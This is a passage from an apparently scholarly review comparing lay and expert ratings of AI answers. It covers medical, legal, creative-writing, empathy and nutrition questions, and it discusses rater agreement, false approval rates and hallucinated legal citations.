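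| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

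Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the models, while lay raters found them all about equally good. This is true of the lay ratings for trustworthiness, where only 0.15 points separate the models. But on whether the answers gave them steps to take, the lay ratings differed by 0.71 points, more than the physicians' ratings for accuracy did, and the lay raters ranked the models in the same order as the physicians. On ease of understanding, they ranked them in the reverse order.

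Lay raters and physicians answered different questions. Lay raters were not asked about accuracy, so the study can't show that they would have missed the difference in accuracy. Physicians saw almost no difference in logical consistency, which is perhaps the quality on their list that a careful lay reader could judge best.

The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The lay raters were about 25 on average, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. The physicians were mostly residents, and their specialties included radiology and anaesthetics. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, roughly 225 words, which may have made them less complete.

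Agreement on individual answers varied between models. For Gemini, lay raters tended to trust answers more when physicians considered them more accurate (a correlation of 0.47). For ChatGPT, this correlation was only 0.03, and lay raters tended to find the more accurate answers harder to understand (−0.37). Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations, eight of which were significant. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of these relationships are probably real, but it is hard to know which.

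### Choosing the best system

Patients and physicians can agree on which system is best, even when neither group is very consistent. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) worked with German patient organisations to collect 80 common questions about lupus and three other autoimmune diseases. They put the questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search, using the AI summary shown above Google's results. Twenty patients, five for each disease, and five rheumatologists ranked the four answers to each question from best to worst.

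| | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Gemini first | 59% | 63% |
| Ranked Google Search last | 55% | 57% |

If the raters had ranked at random, each of these figures would be 25%. The agreement about Google is slightly inflated, because Google showed no summary for eight questions and the researchers automatically ranked it last on those. Without those questions, both groups would still have ranked it last about half the time.

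This agreement is weak evidence about whether patients can detect errors, because the answers seem to have contained few. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate), the physicians' average scores for medical correctness were between 1.23 and 1.98. Kremer and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings of the systems differed significantly for empathy and comprehensibility, but not for correctness. The physicians may therefore have based their rankings largely on how the answers were written, which patients can judge as well. The questions were also about a disease in general, not about decisions for a particular patient.

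Patients can be stricter than physicians when answers do concern such decisions. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 reply to 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. Some patients wanted an explanation, for instance of a test result, while others wanted help with a treatment decision. Three other oncologists judged the accuracy of the replies, and a panel of 20 cancer patients judged their trustworthiness.

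| Type of consultation | Who replied | Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | Oncologists: fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Physician | 77.5% | 95.1% |
| Explanation | GPT-4 | 77.6% | 92.4% |
| Treatment decision | Physician | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| Treatment decision | GPT-4 | 50.7% | 96.9% |

On treatment decisions, patients rated GPT-4's answers 43 percentage points below physicians' answers for trustworthiness, while oncologists rated them only one point lower for accuracy. On explanations, oncologists saw a larger gap in accuracy, but patients saw no difference in trustworthiness. Patients therefore don't seem to have distrusted GPT-4 because they noticed the errors that oncologists found.

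The paper reports that the accuracy gap was significant for treatment decisions but not for explanations. Its published counts suggest the opposite. An ordinary chi-squared test on those counts, the type of test the paper describes, gives p-values of about 0.1 for decisions and 0.001 for explanations.

Patients may have noticed that GPT-4's advice did not fit the person who asked. Many patients left out parts of their medical history because their physicians already knew them, but GPT-4 was given only the messages. Patients rated more than a third of its replies about treatment as less than moderately complete, while the oncologists rated almost 98% of them as fully complete. Patients also found the physicians' replies more empathetic than GPT-4's, whereas the oncologists found the opposite. Another possibility is that patients recognised the chatbot's style and did not want a machine to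 decide their treatment.

Such caution would protect patients from some serious mistakes. In one case, a woman with a history of breast cancer had persistent back pain, and GPT-4 attributed it to her muscles or joints. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. But about 97% of replies are fully accurate, so a patient who distrusts half of them will also reject a lot of good advice.

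### Preferring an answer and finding its errors

Choosing the better of two answers can be much easier than finding what is wrong with either. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, examined these tasks separately. They used 70 questions about medication that doctors and two medical students had sent to an advice centre at Hannover Medical School. Three doctors, with one, four and 23 years of experience, compared the centre's answers with those from GPT-3.5. The study therefore compares levels of expertise but includes no lay raters.

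| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the centre's answer | Found an error in the centre's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 12 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The three doctors almost always agreed on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.943), but agreed much less on whether an answer contained an error (0.486). If the most experienced doctor's findings are the reference standard, the doctor with four years' experience missed at least 16 of ChatGPT's 39 faulty answers, a false approval rate of at least 41%. The rate for the doctor with one year's experience was at least 18%.

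Evaluators need only one good reason to prefer an answer, but they have to check every claim to find all its errors. Some of ChatGPT's mistakes would have been obvious to any doctor, such as its description of Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. An evaluator who notices one of these has enough reason to reject the answer, even if they overlook three others. A developer may therefore choose well between two systems using such preferences, but will miss many errors if they also use them to certify that the chosen system's answers contain none.

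The figure of 0.943 may be weaker evidence about medical judgement than it seems. The evaluators saw the answers in random order, without names, but correctly identified ChatGPT's in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. An evaluator who simply recognised the chatbot's answers and voted against them would have agreed with the others almost perfectly. The three evaluators also co-wrote the study, which adds to the risk of bias.

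Recognising ChatGPT's answers can't fully explain the evaluators' agreement about errors. If they had shared only the view that ChatGPT makes more mistakes, and had otherwise flagged answers at random, each at their own rate, alpha would have been about 0.14. The actual alpha was higher, so they must have noticed many of the same errors. Some of their disagreement was about what counts as an error, since they sometimes included missing information. For example, one of the centre's answers didn't mention that two drugs together increased the risk of bleeding.

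Lay raters might not share the doctors' preference. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the centre's, and in several of the studies above lay raters preferred longer answers. The same preference here would have led them to choose the worse answer nearly every time. Showing the same 70 pairs to patients would have tested this.

### Disagreement among physicians

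How much physicians agree with one another depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers to 200 clinical questions by five models, including the small models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B. Their agreement on whether an answer was correct had a mean kappa of 0.61, but their agreement on how difficult the questions were had an alpha of only 0.21.

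Psychiatrists agreed with one another much less in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), which compared ChatGPT with two specialised systems, MIND and OpenEvidence. Ten psychiatrists rated answers to patients' questions on qualities such as accuracy and safety. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| What physicians judged | Source | Measure | Agreement |
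|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer was correct | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Kappa | 0.61 |
| Whether an answer contained an error | Krichevsky and colleagues | Alpha | 0.49 |
| Whether an answer met a given criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas | Chance-corrected agreement | 0.37 |
| The quality of answers about autoimmune diseases | Kremer and colleagues | Intraclass correlation, single rater | 0.11 |
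| Whether an answer was potentially harmful | Armbruster and colleagues | Kappa | 0.00 |

The rows use different measures, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Physicians seem to agree most when the question is definite and many answers are clearly wrong. Only about 15% of the answers by Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B were correct, which probably made them easier to judge than the mostly sound answers about autoimmune diseases. The field of medicine may matter less. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement in 300 pairs of specialties and found no significant difference in any pair.

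If physicians' ratings are unreliable, lay ratings can't correlate strongly with them, even when both groups are judging the same thing. As a rough rule,

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of lay average × reliability of expert average)

In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the average ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.50 for the ten lay raters and 0.49 for the five physicians. With this reliability, the highest expected correlation between the two groups' ratings is about 0.49. The correlation between lay trust and medical accuracy was 0.47 for Gemini, which is close to this limit. For ChatGPT it was 0.03, which is so far below the limit that unreliable ratings alone are unlikely to explain it.

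Larger panels give more reliable averages. For the rheumatologists, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.11 for one physician to 0.38 for the average of five. At the same level of agreement, an average would need about 33 rheumatologists to reach a reliability of 0.8. Most of the studies above had six or fewer physicians rate each answer. That may be enough to identify the better of two very different systems, but it is too few to settle whether a lay rater was wrong about a particular answer, unless the physicians can point to an error and check it against a guideline or a drug reference.

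## Judging legal answers

Statutes and most court decisions are public, so in principle anyone can check a legal answer against them. But they have to know which country's law applies and whether it is still in force, and notice if the answer omits a rule that would change the result.

### Finding the right law

A legal answer that is correct in one country can be wrong in another. The Open University put six typical questions from its free law clinic to early chatbots, and the first common mistake it lists is using law from the wrong jurisdiction. A tenant in Leeds might spot a reference to a state court, but probably wouldn't realise that a notice period was American.

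The law also changes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. The LexisNexis tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The test came from a real case that had supported it for thirty years. A lay rater who looked up only that case could have become more confident in the wrong answer.

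A web search can also lead to outdated law. South Korea replaced its fire safety code with two new codes in 2022, but *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that search engines often rank the old code highest because people have clicked on it more. A model's stated confidence doesn't give much warning of errors either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that, in a test on Indian contract law, Meta AI made high-confidence errors 31.7% of the time, often by applying rules from before an amendment. Its stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10.

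### Invented and misdescribed authorities

Lawyers support their claims with sources, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains false information or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. By this definition, the tools for lawyers hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they search legal databases before answering.

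*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses real court filings to divide false citations into five types, each of which requires a different kind of check.

| Type of error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Search for it in a database |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Look up the reference and compare the names |
| The page number is wrong | Read the cited page |
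| The quotation is not in the decision | Search the decision for the words |
| The case does not support the claim | Read and understand the decision |

A patient lay rater could find many errors of the first four types, although some checks require a paid database. Finding errors of the last type requires legal understanding. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking an AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case, but a lawyer who reads the case would find that it doesn't support the answer.

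Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations with a non-existent case or a mismatched name fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one at the 1.23% rate and a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so readers have more to check.

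Legal expertise helps only if people use it to check answers. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, some of them filed by lawyers. Laypeople also seem to check rarely. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 accounts by Reddit users who had used AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% reported checking the advice against another model, an authoritative source or a professional, and 19.6% asked an online community before acting, though others may have checked without mentioning it. More than half of those who reported a check had compared several models, which can share the same mistake.

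Indian students who had come across several invented citations reported checking more than those who had come across none (4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8). *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* suggests that students start checking after a bad experience, but it could also be that students who check more find more invented citations.

Even a rater who found every false legal authority could misjudge which model is best. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), experts from a law faculty graded 189 essays by three older models, and a law graduate separately checked every statute and precedent in the essays. The table combines the results for each model.

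| Model | False authorities | Average grade out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 30 |
| o3 | 30% | 30 |

The experts rated o3 level with Claude and well above GPT-4o, although o3 looks much worse than both if judged only by the authorities it cited. GPT-4o cited less than a quarter as many authorities as o3.

### What an answer leaves out

A missing rule is harder for a rater to catch than a false citation, because it gives the rater nothing to look up. Chae and colleagues describe a question about whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area. This helps determine whether the floor is legally "windowless" and so needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. The rule on windowless floors takes its definition of floor area from a decree under the Building Act, which measures the area from the centre lines of the walls. An answer that overlooked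 the decree and used the everyday meaning of floor area would seem complete.

Models often give definite legal answers even when they lack a provision needed to decide the question. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that required two linked provisions, then withheld one of the two. The models could choose "cannot be determined", but GPT-4o still picked a definite answer 28% of the time, and HyperClovaX-14B 57%.

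A statement can also be true but dangerous without a warning. Hagan's *Measuring What Matters* gives the example of telling tenants they may withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs. Many US states allow this, but it is hard to do correctly, and many landlords respond by starting eviction proceedings. Hagan found that the most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as filing deadlines. A tenant who has never heard of a deadline won't notice when an answer omits it.

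### Willingness to act on legal advice

Laypeople may prefer a model's legal advice to a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 288 people in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three specialist lawyers each answered those in their own field.

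In the first experiment, 100 participants each read nine answers from the model and nine from lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half were told whether the model or a lawyer had written each answer. The second experiment, with 78 new participants, repeated the version in which the sources were hidden.

| | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
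|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Participants were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice when they didn't know the source, but not when they did. The evidence that showing the source reduced the gap is weak (p = 0.04, Bayes factor 1.58).

In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to have come from a model or a lawyer. They could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5.

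People's willingness to act on legal advice can differ from their judgement of whether it is correct. They may hesitate over advice that is right but difficult to follow, and readily accept a suggestion to consult a solicitor. One question came from a tenant whose landlord had allowed a dog, then threatened eviction because of a "no pets" clause. The lawyer explained how a spoken promise might have changed the lease, but warned that this would be hard to argue. The model recommended a solicitor or a housing charity if negotiations failed. A participant could reasonably feel more confident about calling a charity without thinking the model had described the law better.

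Schneiders and colleagues say that they did not evaluate whether the advice was accurate. Legal experts confirmed only that shortening some of the lawyers' answers had not changed their meaning. The experiments therefore provide no false approval rate.

The published examples suggest that accuracy would have been worth checking. In one, the council had insisted on plain timber for a person's metal fence, and the model advised them to comply. According to the lawyer, a fence that meets the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special restrictions apply, for instance in a conservation area. In another, someone's father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model accepted this name and described an offence of obstructing the road, while the lawyer presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. *Legal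 Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a model building its answer on a user's mistaken legal premise as the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely.

Some surface cues may have influenced participants, though not length, since the lawyers' answers were longer, averaging 170 words to the model's 124. The model's language was more complex, which participants may have taken as a sign of quality. Three of its 18 answers also opened with words such as "As a lawyer" in the first two experiments, and the researchers removed these words only for the third experiment.

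### What law professors prefer

Participants may also have preferred the model's advice because it was better. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) found that experts can have the same preference. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools wrote answers to 40 questions like those first-year students ask. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student.

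The 16 professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time, and each professor preferred the models' in at least 56% of comparisons. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, meaning likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so the models were about as safe as the best professors, and a few professors accounted for much of the gap.

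Longer answers won more often, but length and the other style features that Salinas and colleagues measured explained only part of the preference. The rest may reflect better content, although the professors did not grade correctness.

Two professors who judged the same pair of answers agreed about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases and legal doctrine, 68% on particular cases or statutes, and 77% on policy. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a shared professional standard, but two people who each picked Gemini's answer at random 76% of the time would agree on about 64% of pairs (0.76² + 0.24²). By this rough calculation, the professors' judgements had little in common beyond a general preference for Gemini, except on policy questions. Their votes are good evidence of which group of answers they preferred, but one professor's vote on a single pair would be a poor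 standard for judging a lay rater's vote.

Vals AI (2025) also found that the AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 75% of its legal research questions.

Lay raters who prefer a model's legal answer have therefore not necessarily been fooled. But the professors' results can't show that the participants in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments were right. The professors judged newer models on US contract law, and the students' questions did not require advice to a client about a real dispute. Only 16 of the 60 professors who had recently taught from the relevant casebook took part.

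### Grading with an official answer

Someone without legal training can grade legal answers much more easily with an answer key. Chae and colleagues tested GPT-4o on real questions to South Korea's National Fire Agency, which had published official replies. Two of the researchers, who work in a data science department, graded the answers using the official replies and the relevant legal texts. Their grades agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88), and they write that reliable grading was feasible without specialised legal expertise.

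This figure measures agreement between the two graders, not between them and lawyers. Both graders could have made the same mistakes. Still, the official reply had already identified and applied the relevant provisions, so the graders mainly had to decide whether two texts meant the same thing.

For comparison, two Greek lawyers who scored models' bar exam answers for *GreekBarBench* (2025) had an alpha of 0.74. In *LEXam* (2025), the scores of three legal experts had an average correlation of 0.70. Both studies used scales of about ten points, and close agreement is harder on such a scale than on a choice between correct and incorrect. These results therefore don't show that the two data scientists were better graders.

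An answer key is less helpful when an answer goes beyond it. Chae and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the answers using the official reply but not the legal texts. It accepted only 3% of the answers that the human graders had rejected, but rejected 15% of those they had accepted, mostly when the official reply was short and the answer contained more specific details. A grader needs the legal texts to judge those details.

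### The missing comparison

No study seems to have asked laypeople and lawyers to rate the same legal answers from a model. Hagan's research came closest. Forty-six members of the public tried AI tools for legal help and gave feedback on how useful and trustworthy they were. Twenty-one legal professionals ranked the qualities of an answer by importance, and legal experts assessed real AI answers. The public and the professionals both considered citations less important than Hagan had expected, but agreement about what makes an answer good doesn't show that they would approve the same answers.

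The missing study need not be expensive, because Schneiders and colleagues have published all 36 answers and each participant's ratings. Several specialists in UK law could judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, marking legal errors and dangerous omissions separately. Researchers could then see whether laypeople were less willing to act on faulty advice, but calculating a false approval rate would require new lay ratings of correctness.

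Another option would be to show laypeople the answers from *JudgmentBench* (2026), for which 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise comparisons. A model was told to write the answers at several levels of quality, so a study could compare laypeople's and lawyers' choices with the intended order as well as with each other. But deliberately weakened answers may be easier to recognise than a model's ordinary mistakes, so lay raters who did well on them could still miss an outdated rule or an omitted deadline.

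## Writing, empathy and research reports: where experts apply other standards

A lawyer can point out that a legal answer omits a filing deadline. A short story, a message of comfort or a long research report often has no such fault, and no fact shows which of two versions is better. A lay rater and an expert may then disagree because they want different things from the text.

### Fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how trained writers and general readers judge imitations of well-known authors. The experts were 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing, and the lay raters were 516 college-educated people from Prolific. The experts also wrote the human imitations, which were excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, but they never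 judged their own.

The AI excerpts came in two versions. For the prompted version, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages by the author. For the fine-tuned version, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Raters saw a human and an AI excerpt without labels. They chose the better written one or, with the author's original passage in view, the one closer to the author's style.

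| AI version and question | Writers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI | Kappa among writers | Kappa among general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The percentages are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. The paper says writers preferred human excerpts to the prompted text by six- to eight-fold, but its ratio divides the odds of choosing AI by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the ordinary odds. For quality, writers chose the human excerpt about 2.7 times as often as the AI one.

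The two groups disagreed about whether prompted models write better than trained writers. Both preferred the writing of fine-tuned models, general readers by a wider margin. Like the law professors, these writers often chose a model's work over their peers'.

A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed on the quality of about 55% of the prompted pairs, when chance alone would give 51%. One general reader's choice therefore says very little about what another will like. A large panel is more informative, as a standard formula shows:

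reliability of a panel = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the agreement between single raters. Nineteen general readers judged each prompted pair, giving a reliability of about 0.62, and three writers judged each pair, giving 0.68. The general readers' collective preference was almost as repeatable as the writers', so it wasn't just noise.

The question about style is closer to a question of fact, because raters could compare both excerpts with the original. General readers hardly agreed with one another about the prompted excerpts and chose the AI's half the time, which suggests that many couldn't tell which imitation was closer. They agreed more about the fine-tuned excerpts and reached the same verdict as the writers. Lay readers may therefore recognise a good imitation when the difference is large enough.

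The writers' dislike of prompted text may also have been partly a dislike of AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly Pangram flagged a prompted excerpt, the less often writers chose it, but this link was much weaker for general readers. Writers may dislike features typical of AI text, such as clichés, or they may have recognised the text as AI-written and rejected it for that reason. The density of clichés explained only about 16% of the link. Asking writers after each choice to guess whether a human or an AI wrote the excerpts would help to separate these explanations.

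Experts and lay readers may also pay attention to different features. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets in which 101 readers judged 1,471 stories and film synopses. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer, using 17 features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They then grouped readers by the features that best predicted their choices. These were readability and richness of language for one group, mostly lay readers, and the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and changes in mood for the other, mostly experts.

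This result is indirect because no dataset contained both critics and lay readers. For example, business students rated film synopses by average writers and a small model, while critics rated synopses by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron. Some of the difference between the groups' ratings may come from the texts they rated.

### Emotional support

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and language models judge 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. People wrote all the supportive messages, so the study measures how well raters judge empathy in general, not in models' answers. The three experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar, all co-authors of the paper. They answered 21 questions about the conversations,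 taken from four existing or new rating schemes.

The table shows agreement as weighted kappa for some of these questions. The experts' figure is the median across the three possible pairs of experts. The crowd's figure is the agreement between the median expert rating and the crowd's average rating, or its single rating where there was only one.

| Question about the supportive message | Experts with one another | Crowd with experts |
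|---|---|---|
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Does it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 |

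Experts agreed most about things visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less when they had to infer what the writer understood. The crowd fell short of the experts on 17 of the 21 questions, even though combining ratings raised its figures.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 0.60, came much closer to the experts than the crowd did. But it had the advantage of three expert-scored examples in its instructions for each scheme. An hour of training didn't close the gap for the crowdworkers who used one of the schemes.

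Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give the writer credit for good intentions.

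For one scheme, the people who had described their problems also reported how the replies made them feel. On six questions, such as whether a reply made the person feel understood, the crowd's ratings matched these reports better than the experts' ratings did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Because raters had to predict the person's reaction, the person's own report is a more natural reference standard than an expert's opinion.

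The crowd may have matched these reports only because both groups rated generously. A constant offset between two sets of ratings lowers weighted kappa, so the experts might have known which replies would help most but underestimated how much people would like all of them. Correlations between the ratings would show whether this happened.

### Advice on diet and mental health

Experts and lay raters can also disagree about advice when both its facts and its presentation matter. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists picked the better answers in their own fields, and ten lay users from Prolific did the same in each field. GPT-4 also judged the answers, with or without an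 instruction to act as an expert.

| Who agreed with whom | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |
| Specialists and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

The abstract gives only the specialists' higher figures, 68% and 64%. These come from the version in which GPT-4 acted as an expert, so the fair comparison is with the lay users' 76%, not their 80%.

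All the figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, as one would expect if each group gave one pooled verdict on each of 25 questions. In that case, the instruction to act as an expert changed the result by only one question per field. Under the ordinary instructions, lay users and specialists would have differed by four questions for diet and five for mental health, which is too few to support the significance the paper reports (p < 0.0001).

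Szymanski and colleagues don't report how often lay users agreed with specialists, and their other figures are consistent with a wide range of agreement. With two options, two groups agree whenever both side with GPT-4 or both side against it. If lay users sided with GPT-4 on 80% of the diet questions and dietitians on 64%, the two groups could have agreed on between 44% and 84% of them. The study shows that a model judge is a better substitute for lay users than for specialists, but it doesn't show how well lay users can replace specialists.

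Some specialists explained their judgements by pointing to errors, such as a misleading claim about carbohydrates. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Other specialists objected to answers that said too much. Another psychologist preferred a short answer partly because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more information could cause needless worry. GPT-4, by contrast, tended to treat extra detail as a sign of clarity.

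In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write their own criteria for good answers. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers, and the ten lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. For three tasks in their field, participants wrote criteria after reading only the question, then revised or added to them after seeing three models' answers.

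For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% each for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For a question about losing weight, another dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a lay user asked for examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods.

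Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts write criteria from professional knowledge, while lay users emphasise clarity, layout and practical use. In nutrition, the clearest difference is in safety. Each dietitian wrote an average of 3.2 criteria about whether a diet was safe, while the lay users wrote none. Before seeing any answers, each dietitian also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria that called for follow-up questions to the user, and the lay users again wrote none.

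The groups differed less in how much they cared about presentation. Across both stages, dietitians wrote an average of 6.4 criteria each about clarity and format, and lay users wrote 7.2. But the dietitians wrote all of theirs after seeing the answers. They seem to have taken clear writing for granted until they read answers that lacked it. These averages are rough because each group had only five people.

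### Degrees of expertise

The studies described so far each treated their experts as a single group. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined how closely experts' knowledge matched the question. They hired five annotators, four with a doctorate and one with a master's degree, to judge long AI-written reports on research questions in computer science. Four of the five annotators specialised in computer science and the other in mathematics.

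In the near-expert condition, the four computer scientists each picked five existing questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert condition, all five annotators wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research. The same person could therefore be a near expert on one report and a deep expert on another.

An AI judge agreed with near experts' preferences in 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts' preferences in 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a deep specialist. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used different questions in the two conditions and had to replace one of the report-writing systems between the two conditions.

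A follow-up gives better evidence that depth of expertise matters. The annotators reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge about whether a passage was relevant to the question. They saw the judge's reasoning where it was available and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. Near experts switched significantly more often than deep experts, who were more likely to call the difference subjective. So a person with a doctorate in computer science may accept a plausible explanation about an unfamiliar topic, much as a lay rater might.

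In both conditions, annotators kept their original verdict in only about 15% to 17% of these cases. In the rest, they either changed their minds or decided that the other view was also reasonable. Experts therefore do not always stand by their first verdict when they reconsider it, and a researcher who counts every disagreement with that verdict as a lay error will overestimate how often lay raters are wrong.

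### When experts can serve as the standard

A lay rater who disagrees with an expert is most clearly wrong when the expert can name a fault that the lay rater would also consider a fault. The lay users who wrote no criteria about safe diets presumably didn't want unsafe ones. They may not have known that a diet could be harmful, or may have assumed that any answer would be safe. If they changed their verdict after a dietitian explained the danger, the original disagreement was due to a difference in knowledge rather than values.

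Researchers could test whether lay raters disagree with experts because they lack information by showing them the expert's reason and letting them choose again. A fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, so some raters should see an equally well-written but unsound reason. If sound reasons change many more verdicts than unsound ones, the lay raters probably lacked information.

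If the lay rater understands the expert's reason and still prefers the other text, the difference is probably one of taste. A general reader may agree that a story contains familiar phrases and enjoy it anyway. The writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did, but this doesn't show that their taste is correct, because they had trained in similar programmes, which may have taught them to value the same things.

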